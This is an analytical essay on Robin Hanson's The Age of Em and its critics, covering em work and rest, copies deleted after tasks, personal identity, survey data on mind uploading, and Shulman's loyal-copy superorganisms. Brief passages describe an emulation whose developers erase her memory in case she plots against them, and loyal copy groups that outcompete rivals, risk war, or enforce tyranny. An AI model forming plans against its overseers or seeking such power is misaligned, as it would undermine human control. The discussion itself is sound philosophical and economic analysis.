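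An employer who cared only about output would still allow some rest. Hanson cites research in which mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute. A worker who goes an hour without a break ends it 6% below her best and needs six minutes to recover, so she averages 88% of her best over the 66 minutes. With a break every two hours she would average 85%, and with a break every four hours 80%. If she worked for 12 hours without stopping and kept tiring at the same rate, she would finish at 28% of her best and average 64%. The employer therefore benefits from giving her a break every hour or so, which takes up roughly a tenth of the day. Running her faster during the break wouldn't save money, because hardware cost rises in proportion to speed, so six subjective minutes cost about the same at any speed.

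This reasoning applies only to ems who continue to exist. An employer could end a tired copy after an hour and start a rested one, which would average 97% with no breaks. For this reason, Hanson expects many short-lived copies to last about an hour. But the employer would lose anything useful the copy had learned in that hour, so jobs in which experience builds up would go to ems who rest.

In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson argues that even a sufficiently devoted worker would need breaks, because their benefit doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. He also argues that several other human habits are useful. A wandering mind can notice a problem that a focused one misses, and love and sex help people form relationships, which matter at work. All of these habits would survive in the em economy, but like Edith's evenings off, only to the extent that they pay for themselves.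 For example, an employer who found a cheaper way to notice problems would have no reason to let workers daydream.

### Old workers and slow retirement

People today do their best work at around 40 to 50. Hanson thinks most ems would have a subjective age between 50 and a few centuries, because employers would want copies of a worker from her most productive years. He expects that after a few centuries her mind would become too inflexible for her to compete with younger ems.

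Some of Hanson's evidence about peak ages comes from Galenson's figures on artists. Painters who work by trial and error peak at about 46 to 52, and film directors of the same type at 45 to 63. Painters who start from a clear concept peak at 24 to 34. These figures support Hanson's view that the best age depends on the job, but they are little help in predicting how well a 200-year-old would work, since no one has lived that long.

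Hanson also expects a society of old ems to be calm and law-abiding, because older people lie less, commit fewer crimes, worry less, and are more trusting and more attached to the people around them. But some of this change in humans may come from an ageing body or from having raised children, and an em who had gone through neither might stay as restless at 90 as she was at 30.

Hanson expects employers to want steady performance from workers but uneven performance from trainees. Suppose 100 copies of one person train in different ways, and an employer then makes a million copies of the best. The employer loses little if most of the 100 do badly, so risky training methods are worth trying. Afterwards a million ems remember a hard youth in which they beat the odds, and at most 99 remember failing.

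An em who can no longer compete may retire by slowing down. Alexander gives the example of an em with $10 in savings who costs $100 a year to run at normal speed. At that speed, her savings would last about five weeks. At a thousandth of normal speed, she would cost ten cents a year, which is what $10 earns at 1% interest, so she could run indefinitely. The fraction of normal speed that a retiree can afford forever is her savings times the interest rate, divided by the yearly cost of normal speed.

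In this example the retiree takes about 19 years to experience one subjective week. Alexander also mentions an alternative in which a thousand copies pool their savings, one chosen at random survives, and the rest end. If each has $10, the pool of $10,000 earns $100 a year, enough to run the survivor at normal speed. Either way the copies together buy one subjective year of life per calendar year, but pooling gives all of it to one copy.

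Interest rates would probably be far above 1% in an economy that doubled every month, so retirees might not have to slow down so much. Their greater problem is that they depend on a civilisation that changes thousands of times faster than they do. If it collapsed after two calendar years, an em who had retired at the start and ran at a thousandth of human speed would have experienced about 17 and a half hours of retirement.

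### Foragers, farmers and ems

Hanson bases his broadest prediction about em values on a division of human history into three ways of life. People foraged until about 10,000 years ago, then farmed, and took up industry in the last few hundred years. Foragers lived in bands of roughly 20 to 50. They shared food, disapproved of bragging and open dominance, and spent a lot of time on music, art and gossip. Farmers had property, social classes and wars. They worked harder at duller tasks, planned further ahead, disciplined their children more and were less tolerant of sex outside marriage.

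Hanson thinks forager behaviour comes more naturally to humans than farmer behaviour, because they evolved with it. Farming societies had to change how people lived through conformity, religion and fear of the consequences of straying. As people grow rich, they fear those consequences less and drift back towards forager habits. At work, however, they have moved further from those habits, and now put up with more orders and public ranking than most farmers would have. He thinks they accept this because their incomes depend on it.

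Part of Hanson's evidence comes from international surveys of values, in which people in poor nations put more weight on conformity, security, marriage, religion, patriotism, hard work and authority, while people in rich nations care more about self-direction, tolerance, pleasure and leisure. He also cites a count of phrases in books over the past two centuries, in which "I must" and "duties" became rarer while "I want" and "rights" became more common. He calls the present a "dreamtime", a short period in which wealth protects people from the consequences of badly adapted behaviour, such as having too few children to replace themselves. He suggests that ems may return to farmer-like values because they would earn close to subsistence wages.

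Hanson expects ems to resemble farmers in being religious, married and hard-working, with less democracy and sharper class divisions than we have. But he also expects them to differ from farmers in having weaker gender differences and little contact with children, whereas large families were central to farming life.

Caplan objected on Econlib that income and conservatism have almost no correlation. He thought it more accurate to say that rich people and rich societies are more socially liberal and more economically conservative. Hanson answered that he had been writing about differences between nations and had explained which kind of conservatism he meant. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that most readers would take the word in its usual sense and be confused.

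Both economists could be right about the facts. For example, 70% of people in a poor country and 40% in a rich one might hold traditional values, with rich and poor households within each country equally likely to hold them. Income would then not predict values within either country, but the two countries would still differ as Hanson describes. He had also said in the book that he was not claiming wealth was the main reason individuals hold liberal attitudes. But Caplan gave no figures for his claim, and a difference between rich and poor nations doesn't show that wealth caused it.

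The prediction has a weakness that neither of them raised. In Hanson's account, farmers kept to strict rules because they feared dangers such as hunger, disease and invasion. Ems would be poor but wouldn't face most of those dangers. An em might fear losing her job or having her mind stolen, but she would never go hungry, and she might remember growing up in a rich country. It isn't clear that low pay alone would make her devout. Hanson can also reach the same prediction through selection. If religious and hard-working people are more productive, employers will copy them, whether or not poverty changes anyone's values. The forecast then depends more on his guess about whom employers would choose, the part of the book that Caplan attacks most strongly.

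### Would employers copy robot-like people?

Hanson often reasons that because humans usually act in a certain way, ems will too. But he also expects employers to copy a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan thinks that if employers picked the humble, robot-like workaholics he would welcome as safe, most of the book's details would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

Caplan gives an economic reason to expect that choice in *Robin's Turing Test*, published in his newsletter, Bet On It. A docile slave is more profitable because the owner doesn't have to spend resources frightening him into obedience. Caplan assumes that ems would be slaves because most humans, and therefore most legal systems, wouldn't regard them as people. He also thinks terror could work on ems who weren't docile, as it did on Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did complex work quickly under threat of death. Historical slave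 owners often punished people wrongly because they couldn't tell who was slacking, but an employer who knows what thousands of identical copies can do would make fewer mistakes.

Hanson replies that slaves have seldom been especially productive, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. For work that needs creativity or initiative, he thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not robot-like and don't work out of fear. Subsistence wages would also leave little profit in owning an em, since the owner would have to pay for the same hardware. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* he adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned would expect their ems to be treated decently, or someone would have to kill them against their will.

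This last point protects the first ems better than the later ones. A volunteer can negotiate terms for her copies, but if someone steals one, or a court in another country ignores the contract, she is no longer alive to object. Hanson predicts that ems would fear "mind theft" more than the death of any one copy.

Hanson and Caplan also tried to measure how much of the book depended on this dispute. Hanson had asked critics, in Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, to judge whether his forecasts followed from standard academic theory once they accepted his scenario. Caplan said that if employers copied robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of the details would be wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan checked pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and lowered his figure to 80%. Hanson then reviewed Caplan's 23 quotations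 and set aside four that he thought Caplan had misread or hadn't really judged. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%. Six of those disagreements came from the belief that ems would be robot-like. Without them, Hanson said, Caplan would be rejecting only 31% of the claims.

Nineteen claims are too few to give the percentages much weight, but the objections that depended on docility were about ems' character and social behaviour. Caplan thinks ems would have no personality in a human sense, join groups only when ordered to, never argue, and be upset only by disappointing their masters. His other objections were to claims about matters such as cities, innovation and computer security, which depend less on an em's character. So if Caplan is right about selection, the book could be a fair guide to where ems would live but wrong about what they would care about.

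How far Caplan is right probably depends on the kind of work. When a job's output is clear and easy to count, as in drafting standard contracts, an employer has good reason to copy someone who never argues. A manager who never argues is less useful, since she won't tell anyone that a plan is bad. Hanson's list of likely em traits includes agreeableness and conscientiousness, which partly match Caplan's humble workaholic. The em economy might well contain many docile drafters working for a smaller number of managers who argue.

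### Whose standards?

Hanson recognises that many readers will dislike the em era. He advises them to look at it first as its typical residents would, and to learn what those ems enjoy, what they take pride in and how they would criticise us. He allows that readers who still reject that future may be staying true to their own core values.

Hanson bases this advice on a comparison with the past. Most people today would be shocked by their farming ancestors' attitudes to war, slavery and marriage, and he thinks those ancestors would be shocked by ours. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Lantz, paraphrases some examples Hanson gave in a conversation about AI with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Ancient people would see that we had abandoned their gods, talked back to our elders, and put romance ahead of duty to our families. Our disgust at ems doesn't prove much if our ancestors' disgust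 at us doesn't prove that modern life is bad.

Mowshowitz disagreed about the ancestors. He thought that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock and like a lot about our world, including our longer lives and better houses, and that most people from the past would, on reflection, accept our rejection of slavery. Hanson wanted to separate such gains in wealth and power from changes in values. The distinction matters for ems because a farmer from the past would already have wanted what modern medicine provides, while a future in which ems work 12 hours a day and love it offers a person today nothing she wants, unless she values there being many more people.

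Alexander has a different objection. He dislikes the habit of approving all future values in advance, which people justify by saying that our ancestors were wrong to disapprove of us. He thinks people manage this only because they imagine futures slightly more progressive than the present. He recalls a science-fiction story set in a pleasant future where rape was legal, and readers who were furious with its author for even suggesting such a thing. Those readers were open only to future values that didn't really offend them. Alexander gives Hanson credit for describing a future that does offend people, but is less sure that Hanson deserves credit for not being upset by it. The em era has little crime and full employment, but so does the society in *Brave New World*. Alexander admits that his own values are "provincial and arbitrary" and thinks he may defend them anyway.

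That position is consistent, but no one can use it to decide which changes to resist. An ancient farmer could have defended slavery in the same words. Alexander objects more specifically that ems would lose parts of life one at a time, beginning with their bodies and the ordinary wish for children, and later perhaps their leisure and their capacity to think about anything but work. He regards the end result as nearly the same as an economy of machines that trade only with each other.

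Hanson replied that Alexander seems to find value only in leisure, although Alexander holds a demanding job as a psychiatrist and writes long essays in his spare time. Hanson thinks many copies of Alexander, more or less as he is, would be in demand in an em economy. He argues that we shouldn't despise ems for being workaholics, since most of the people we admire are workaholics too.

We usually admire such people partly because of what their work achieves. Someone who gives up her evenings to earn the rent on her own hardware has a sadder life than a surgeon who gives them up to save patients, even if both are equally absorbed in their work. In a comment below Caplan's review, Hanson described the em economy as one that mostly produces what ems need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling. Farming villages likewise grew food mainly to feed the people who grew it, and few people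 think those lives were worthless. So Hanson's description counts against claims that em work would be glorious, but it hardly shows that em lives would be empty.

The typical em is also a poor judge of its own world. Hanson says that to most ems it would seem good to be an em, and he is probably right. But employers would have picked people who like the work, trained many copies and kept the successes, and replaced depressed ems with earlier versions of themselves, so ems would report being content whether or not the world had lost something valuable. Modern people have a milder version of the same bias, because they grew up with the values they use to judge their own time. Ems' reports are still good evidence that they don't suffer, but weak evidence about whether they have lost things they can no longer miss.

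### Hanson's scores

On Econlib (2016), Caplan asked Hanson to rate the Earth as it is, the em era as the book describes it, and an em era in which humans die out within a year, on a scale from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise. Hanson replied that he had written as an expert on facts rather than values. Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson then answered slightly different questions, with 0 as the worst possible future and 10 as the best.

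| Future | Hanson's score |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without ems or other AI until they naturally die out | 2 |
| Civilisation reaches the em stage | 5 |
| Civilisation reaches the em stage, and biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

Caplan was appalled that human extinction lowered the score by only a tenth of a point. Hanson answered that a tenth of a point is an enormous harm if the whole future is worth an enormous amount. This is fair, but the scores still imply startling choices. If they measure value, we can average them by probability. A 90% chance of reaching the em stage with humans alive, and a 10% chance of never reaching it, is then worth 4.7. A 95% chance of reaching it with humans certain to die out afterwards is worth about 4.76, so Hanson would have to prefer the second gamble.

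The scores are weaker evidence of his view of em lives. He gave the em stage a 5 because it would offer a decent chance of going further, so most of the three-point gain may come from what happens after the ems. Someone who thought em life rather grim could still give the same score if they expected a civilisation without ems or AI to stay small and then end.

Caplan is also horrified because he doesn't believe that ems would be conscious. To him, an em economy without humans would have no conscious beings, so no number of ems could make up for the loss of humans. Hanson mocked this as a theory in which a creature matters only if it contains enough oxygen atoms. Their disagreement over extinction is therefore mainly about whether ems matter, and only partly about whether values may change. Someone who accepts that ems are conscious could agree with Hanson that they matter and still see their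 values as a loss.

### Hanson ten years later

Hanson has not changed his mind much about what he wants. In Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded about ten years after the book came out, he calls the em era a fairly positive picture that many other people found dystopian. He gives the scenario at least a 1% chance, which he considers enough to justify one book, and still thinks there is a substantial chance that ems will be the first human-level AI. But he now fears that they will arrive later than he had hoped. He wants future people to be very numerous, to spread over much more of space, and to find their lives about as meaningful as most humans ever have. He doesn't much mind whether they share his culture or habits.

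Hanson has become more worried about the present, for reasons he explained to Ivan in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. In 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. Most were close to the edge of survival, and those that adopted harmful customs soon disappeared. Nation states replaced them with one or two hundred national cultures, and the world's elites have since merged into something close to a single culture. Hanson thinks harmful customs can now spread unchecked, because few cultures are left to compete and wealth protects them from their mistakes. He calls this cultural drift and regards falling birth rates as its clearest symptom.

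In the Overcoming Bias post *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson suggests that ems or human-level AI could end cultural drift. People who don't want markets to control more of human life may let markets control AIs, and competition would then favour AI cultures that work. He fears that people might prevent this by protecting AIs from competition or forcing them to keep human values. Hanson has thus come to hope for the selection that filled a profession with copies of Edith. He can promise only that it would produce cultures that are good at surviving and spreading. As he wrote in *The Age of Em*, there is no guarantee that behaviour which spreads well is good for the world as a whole.

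## Copies deleted after a task

Most of the ems described so far live long enough to marry, grow old and retire, but the short-lived copies that would save an employer the cost of rest breaks do not. Hanson calls such a copy a spur. An employer makes it for one short task and ends it when the task is done. If ending a spur kills someone, killing is routine in an em economy. If the worker only loses the memory of an afternoon, there may be little to object to. Which of these is true depends on what makes a later mind the same person as an earlier one, so it also bears on whether ems continue human lives at all.

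### A thousand copies before breakfast

Slate Star Codex applies the same method to sleep. An emulated surgeon performs five operations a day and doesn't need to remember anything from one day to the next. Her employer gives her one good night's sleep, saves her state and starts every copy from that morning. The employer deletes each copy when she tires, so none of them needs to sleep.

In a second arrangement, the original is on holiday every day. Each morning her employer makes 1,000 copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. This means 1,000 of the 1,001 minds running, or 99.9%, are at work. But every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, so she arrives in a good mood and does a full day's work.

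After a year, the original has had 365 days off, and her copies have worked 365,000 days that nobody remembers. If a visitor asked her and the last day's 1,000 copies how their year had been, they would all describe a wonderful one, because each copy remembers her days off and only one day of work.

It is hard to say whether the original should expect work or a day off when she goes to bed. In the morning, 1,001 people will remember being her. If they all have an equal claim to be her future, she should expect to wake up at work, at odds of 1,000 to 1. If only the one who goes on living counts, she should expect another day off. She can't settle this from experience, because whoever gets the day off will always remember a long run of days off, however bad the odds were each night.

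### A death or a lost day

On one account, a spur becomes a separate person as soon as her experiences differ from the original's, so deleting her is a death. On another, she and the original are the same person, who has only lost the memory of a day's work. Hanson's essay *Is Forgotten Party Death?* compares this loss to forgetting a party, which most people would not consider a death.

The two cases differ physically. The partygoer's brain is still alive the next day, while the process that ran the spur has stopped. Someone who thinks a person is a living body or brain will find that difference decisive. But that view is awkward for an em to hold, because an em has no lasting body. If survival depended on keeping the same hardware, an em would die whenever a technician moved her to a new computer.

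The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a way to treat the two cases alike. Chalmers summarises Parfit's argument from fission, in which surgeons separate the two halves of a person's brain and each half goes on working in its own body. Both resulting people remember the original's life. They can't both be identical to her, since they are not identical to each other. But if only one half had survived, we would probably say that she had survived, and it would be odd if the survival of the other half meant that she had died. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, not identity. This continuity is the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person to her later selves, and she can have it with two successors at once.

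This is reassuring for the worker before she is copied, because she will have 1,001 successors and one of them has a long future, but less so for the spur at the end of her shift, because nobody will remember her day. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discusses a similar case, in which a person who takes certain sleeping pills stays awake for an hour but later remembers only the first half. During the second half hour, he is cut off from his own future in much the same way as the spur. Parfit thought that ending like the spur, while someone else carried on nearly all of one's psychology, was about as good as ordinary survival.

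His view makes the loss a matter of degree, smaller for short spurs than for long ones. A spur who is deleted after a day loses a day's memories. One who works on a project for ten years, falls in love with a colleague and changes her mind about religion loses ten years, and by then the original is quite unlike her. Employers would gain from longer spurs whenever experience on the job was useful, so the usual length could gradually rise from a day to several years without anyone deciding at what point deleting a spur had become killing.

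Consent matters too, even if deleting a spur is more like making her forget a day than killing her. Drugging a guest so that she forgets a party would still wrong her. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) describes an imagined emulation called Emma, whose developers test her by deceiving her and erase her memory whenever she makes a choice they dislike. They also erase it regularly when she behaves well, in case she is forming plans against them. Emma never agreed to this, whereas the spur remembers agreeing that morning. But the spur agreed when she still had a chance of getting the holiday, and she may feel differently by evening. An employer who took consent seriously would ask again at the end of the shift and save the state of any spur who wanted to go on. Storing that state should cost much less than running her.

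### Dave and his upload

Chalmers examines the earlier step in which a human becomes an em. He gives one argument that a destructive scan kills the person and another that it doesn't.

In the pessimistic argument, technicians upload Dave without damaging his brain, which results in two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends because he is Dave, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn him into Dave. So a destructive upload kills Dave and replaces him with a digital twin.

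In Chalmers's optimistic argument, Dave has 1% of his brain replaced each month with circuits that do the same job. It seems absurd that any one replacement could kill him, so the fully digital Dave after 100 months should still be Dave. Chalmers then shortens the process to hours, minutes and seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, which is a destructive upload.

The conclusions contradict each other, so at least one argument fails. Chalmers thinks the optimist should answer the first argument by treating the upload as fission, with Dave surviving as both BioDave and DigiDave. The pessimist's best answer to the second argument is that the intermediate stages preserve the person's identity, just as a ship remains the same ship if its planks are replaced one at a time, but not if a replica is built from scratch. Chalmers leans towards optimism, though he would hesitate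 before a destructive upload and thinks gradual uploading is safest.

In *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, Wiley (2023) rejects the common view that the person with the original body keeps the identity and the upload is only a copy. Wang (2026) argues that any consciousness an upload has belongs to "it" and no longer to "me".

Pessimists can argue that BioDave has a claim to be Dave that DigiDave lacks, because BioDave has Dave's body. That argument doesn't help with spurs. When an em wakes as 1,001 identical minds, none of them has a body, and the employer could draw lots to decide which one gets the holiday and escapes deletion. Calling that one the "original" would mean only that it was spared. A theory on which a person survives as her closest successor can't pick her out either, since all 1,001 are equally close. The remaining options are the fission account,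 on which the worker survives as all of them, and a stricter view on which she survives as none of them because copying itself is fatal.

### What philosophers and the public think

A 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers reports that 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% the view that the person dies. The rest were undecided or rejected the question. The philosophers' answers depended heavily on what they thought a person was. On a "further-fact" view, identity depends on something beyond body and psychology, such as a soul.

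| View of personal identity | Share of philosophers | Say survival | Say death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

The 2020 follow-up survey went to a wider group and added a question about uploading: "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report that about 54% chose or leaned towards death and 27% survival. Some of the extra pessimism may come from doubts about whether an emulation would be conscious, which don't arise for a duplicate made of flesh. Neither question mentions a second copy that lives on, so the results provide little direct evidence about spurs.

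Research on the wider public has mostly measured moral approval. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues ran four studies in the United States and Finland with 952 people in total. Participants read about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his body that replace his neurons one by one and copy them to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. In one study, 160 visitors to a Finnish library read versions in which he woke up in a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Approval didn't differ detectably between the versions. In another, with 221 people, approval didn't differ detectably depending on whether his heart stopped as well as his brain. Only about 40 to 55 people read each version, so both experiments could easily have missed a modest effect.

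The readers' own attitudes predicted more. People who cared about moral purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned the scientist more, and fans of science fiction condemned him less. People who accepted suicide also seem to have been more accepting of uploading. Laakasuo and colleagues reported the opposite and concluded that people don't see uploading as suicide, but they apparently misread their scale, since by their own description high scores meant accepting suicide. The link disappeared once they accounted for general moral attitudes.

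In a larger study, *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,007 English speakers to test whether uploading appeals to selfish people. Approval of uploading correlated at 0.18 with Machiavellianism, a tendency to be calculating and manipulative, and at 0.26 with willingness to harm one person to save several. Machiavellianism accounts for only about 3% of the variation in approval, and approving of someone else's upload isn't the same as volunteering. Even a weak link would matter, though, if the first volunteers became the founders of large clans.

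*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) used the same participants. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among people who didn't believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among believers. The overall average was about 4.2, just above the midpoint.

In both papers, the researchers deliberately had the scientist's body die so that nobody would be thinking about two copies of one mind. That was sensible for their purposes, but it removed the feature that makes spurs difficult. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports that people's judgements fit a very minimal account of what a person needs to survive. If the same holds for spurs, the public may accept deletion more readily than philosophers do.

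### What the ems' agreement is worth

Slate Star Codex points out that an em economy can use spurs, copies deleted after a short task, without anyone settling whether deletion harms them. At least some ems will regard deletion as harmless and volunteer for these tasks. Those who refuse will be left with the work that spurs can't do.

Suppose employers scan 1,000 people, and 50 of them accept deletion. Each of the 50 keeps an original running and supplies 1,000 spurs a day, while the other 950 run as single ems. There are then 51,000 ems, and just over 98% of them accept deletion, compared with 5% of the people scanned.

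Agreement among emulated humans that deleting a copy after a task isn't death is almost no evidence either way, because selection would produce that agreement even if every deletion were a death. A deleted copy can't report that she was wrong, and the original, the only one left to ask, has no experience of being deleted.

Human horror at deletion has a similar weakness as evidence. Natural selection gave people a strong fear of death because those who lacked it tended to leave fewer descendants. This happened in a world without copies, where the end of a body was always the end of a person, so the fear would probably be just as strong even if being deleted while a near-duplicate lived on were harmless. If the origin of the ems' calm is a reason to dismiss it, the origin of human fear is a reason to be at least a little suspicious of that fear too.

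A pollster could learn more by counting scanned people instead of copies, which brings the figure back down to 5%. Better still, she could interview spurs in the last hour of a shift. They all began the day accepting deletion, so if 300 out of 1,000 now asked not to be deleted, selection could not explain the change. But employers would soon stop copying a worker whose spurs objected, and the remaining workers would be those whose spurs still accepted deletion. The pollster would have to interview spurs before this happened, or find the records of workers whom employers had dropped.

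### If nobody is there to delete

Caplan would dismiss the whole problem because he doubts that ems are conscious. He asks in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* why "mere simulations" would be conscious at all. In Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he complains that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind but builds the entire book on the assumption that ems are as human as anyone else. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that this was a complaint about language, and that nobody could read a book that replaced the word "people" with a long disclaimer about machines that act like humans. That is a fair defence of his wording, but it doesn't help decide whether a deleted spur was a person.

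Chalmers gives the fullest answer. He grants that nobody knows how a computer could be conscious, but says the same is true of a lump of neurons, and he sees no difference in principle between them. He then returns to the gradual upload, in which each new part does exactly what the old part did, so Dave behaves normally throughout and keeps saying that he is conscious. His consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade slowly or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or some even smaller part, would have ended a rich inner life. If it faded, Dave might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that he saw colours, even though his reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would stay.

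Chalmers's argument rests partly on Dave's reports and partly on how strange it would be for a thinking person to be so wrong about his own experience. A sceptic can reply that the reports prove nothing, since the engineers chose parts that guaranteed Dave would go on making them, but must then accept that Dave is this wrong about his experience. Chalmers also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that neurons do. His argument covers only faithful copies, so it can't rule out that competition might later remove consciousness from minds that began with it.

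If Caplan is right, deletion harms nobody. But someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that ems are conscious, and a 30% chance that deletion is death if they are, should expect an average of 30 deaths a day from this one worker's spurs.

### What exactly continues

People who ask whether ems would carry on human life may want particular people to go on living, human beings to go on existing, or the world to go on containing what humans care about, such as friendship, curiosity and pleasure. These have been closely linked through ordinary history, because individuals die but their children are human and mostly care about similar things. With ems, one could continue without the others.

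On Econlib, a commenter called Jared asked Caplan to imagine that everyone wakes up tomorrow inside a computer, mentally unchanged, with robot bodies available at almost no cost. Nearly everything people care about could continue. Whether any of the people had survived would depend on Chalmers's two arguments, but the biological human species would be gone. Another commenter, Peter Gerdes, doubted that even this loss would be permanent, since a civilisation able to scan brains should find it much easier to make egg and sperm cells and start the species again.

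Emma's developers built her by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she has a human kind of mind but isn't a continuation of any particular person. An AI that loved music and was a loyal friend would continue some of what humans care about without continuing any person or the species.

The bookkeepers from the start of the report show the opposite case, in which people survive but their values change. Each copy remembers the day before and carries on its plans, so on Parfit's view each day preserves what matters in survival. Yet over time, a woman with friends becomes ten million workers who want only balanced ledgers. Personal survival does not protect a person's values, because continuity requires only that each day resemble the last. Deleting copies after each task could protect those values better, since a clan that made every copy from the same saved state would give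 none of them time to change.

The surgeon on permanent holiday keeps her friends, tastes and free time as long as her spurs, the copies deleted after a task, earn enough to pay the rent. If a spur's day is a day of her own that she has forgotten, she works a great deal and remembers only her leisure. But if each spur is a separate person, only one mind in 1,001 has any leisure, and the other thousand each live for a single shift.

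## Groups of loyal copies

A spur can accept deletion calmly and still be selfish. The surgeon's copies accept it because someone will wake up tomorrow remembering their life, but each would rather have the holiday than the shift. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered ems who would give up their own existence for aims they share with their fellow copies. He called a group of such ems a superorganism, and argued that in an unregulated market these groups would probably become most of the em population. In a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared these groups to insect colonies and the cells of a body.

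The argument doesn't depend on the members' reasons. Some might think, with Parfit, that a close copy is as good as survival. Others might regard deletion as death but accept it anyway, like a soldier who is willing to die for her country. Shulman thinks such a soldier might die a hundred million times if other copies would take up her plans. Even an em who cares only about her own future might want loyal successors. Suppose A is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both. If A does nothing, each copy will favour herself. A gets more of what she wants if B and C care about each other, so she has a reason to change herself before the split so that they will.

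### How loyalty could pay

Shulman starts from the fact that nobody works at their best all day. A group could save a member's state regularly, find the member's most productive moment, and start a copy from it whenever a short task came up. *The Age of Em* suggests that ems could afford to save a state every five subjective minutes. If a job needs background knowledge, the group lets one copy learn it, saves that copy's state, and starts the rest from there. Shulman guessed that this could multiply output several times on tasks of under an hour. *The Age of Em* similarly estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three.

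Training offers larger gains because its gains accumulate. A group could put thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of teaching, keep the best performers as the starting point for the next round, and delete the others. It could also try changes to the emulation software, most of which would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. Both kinds of experiment require members who are willing to be failed experiments. Some discoveries would work only on the mind the group had experimented on. Her rivals couldn't use a teaching method that suits only Edith's brain, so her group's lead would grow with every round.

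At subsistence wages, even a small lead in productivity could be decisive. If a loyal group's copies draft 10% more contracts on the same computer, the group can offer 10% more rent for it. Ems outside the group have no surplus to match that offer.

The group also has to know that its members are loyal. Copies of one saved state begin with the same motives, so the group can learn about all of them by testing some. It can stage temptations and emergencies and directly inspect the activity inside a copy's emulation as it decides. Members then agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience can change them.

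Copies who can trust each other this far need less help from courts. Edith's copies could have kept more than three times as much money in total by limiting their number instead of undercutting one another, but any one of them could have gained by making cheap copies of her own. Loyal copies wouldn't do so. Shulman makes the same point about training research, which someone has to pay for. If a better-trained em copies herself freely, her wage soon falls to the cost of hardware and the researchers recover very little. Ordinary developers would need patents and police to prevent this, while a loyal group would limit its own copying.

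### War between two powers

Shulman expects differences between countries to make regulation difficult. If one country allows loyal groups and another forbids them, a small difference in growth rates soon becomes a large difference in power. For example, if their economies start at the same size, and the first doubles every four weeks and the second every five, the first will be about six times as large after a year.

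He then imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will completely destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. This is a disaster for a population of self-concerned individuals, since each faces a 90% chance of death. Shulman writes that losing 90% of its members would be no worse for a superorganism than an ordinary day's deletions, because it could soon build new hardware from the spoils and fill it with copies.

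The comparison with ordinary deletion understates the attacker's losses. When a group deletes a spur, it can reuse the computer, but a bomb destroys the computer too. *The Age of Em* makes a similar point in its chapter on inequality and war, that ems need not fear death but still fear the destruction war brings. In an economy that doubles every month, a group reduced to a tenth of its size would need more than three months to recover, not counting any spoils. A third power of the same original size that stayed out of the war would meanwhile be ten times as strong. So the example works best if there are exactly two powers. Shulman is still right that loyal populations would lack one ordinary reason to avoid war, which is that the people who would fight don't want to die.

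### Fixed values, and whose they are

The saved states that make a group dangerous could also protect human values. Suppose that on each subjective day, an em has a one in 10,000 chance of an experience that changes her deepest loyalties. Over 30 years of continuous life, the chance of at least one such change is about two in three. If her group restores her from the same saved state every morning, the chance that she has changed never rises above one in 10,000. In a police force of a billion such copies, about 100,000 would change each day, and the next morning's restore would undo those changes.

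No human institution can pass on its values unchanged, because parents and schools have to teach each generation afresh, and children dispute what they are taught. Ems could in principle keep a commitment to free speech, or to the welfare of biological humans, exactly as its founders held it. Shulman imagines one loyal official for every other resident, which would be enough to enforce a liberal constitution in great detail or to maintain a permanent tyranny.

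Loyal groups could also keep agreements with each other. Shulman describes inspection teams of copies from each side, who would look everywhere for treaty violations. Every inspector could raise the alarm independently. Messages home would be public and too short to hide a code, and the teams would regularly return to earlier saved states, so no country would have to fear that inspectors were collecting its secrets. He thinks groups might use such methods to unite under one authority and stop competing in ways that destroy what they value.

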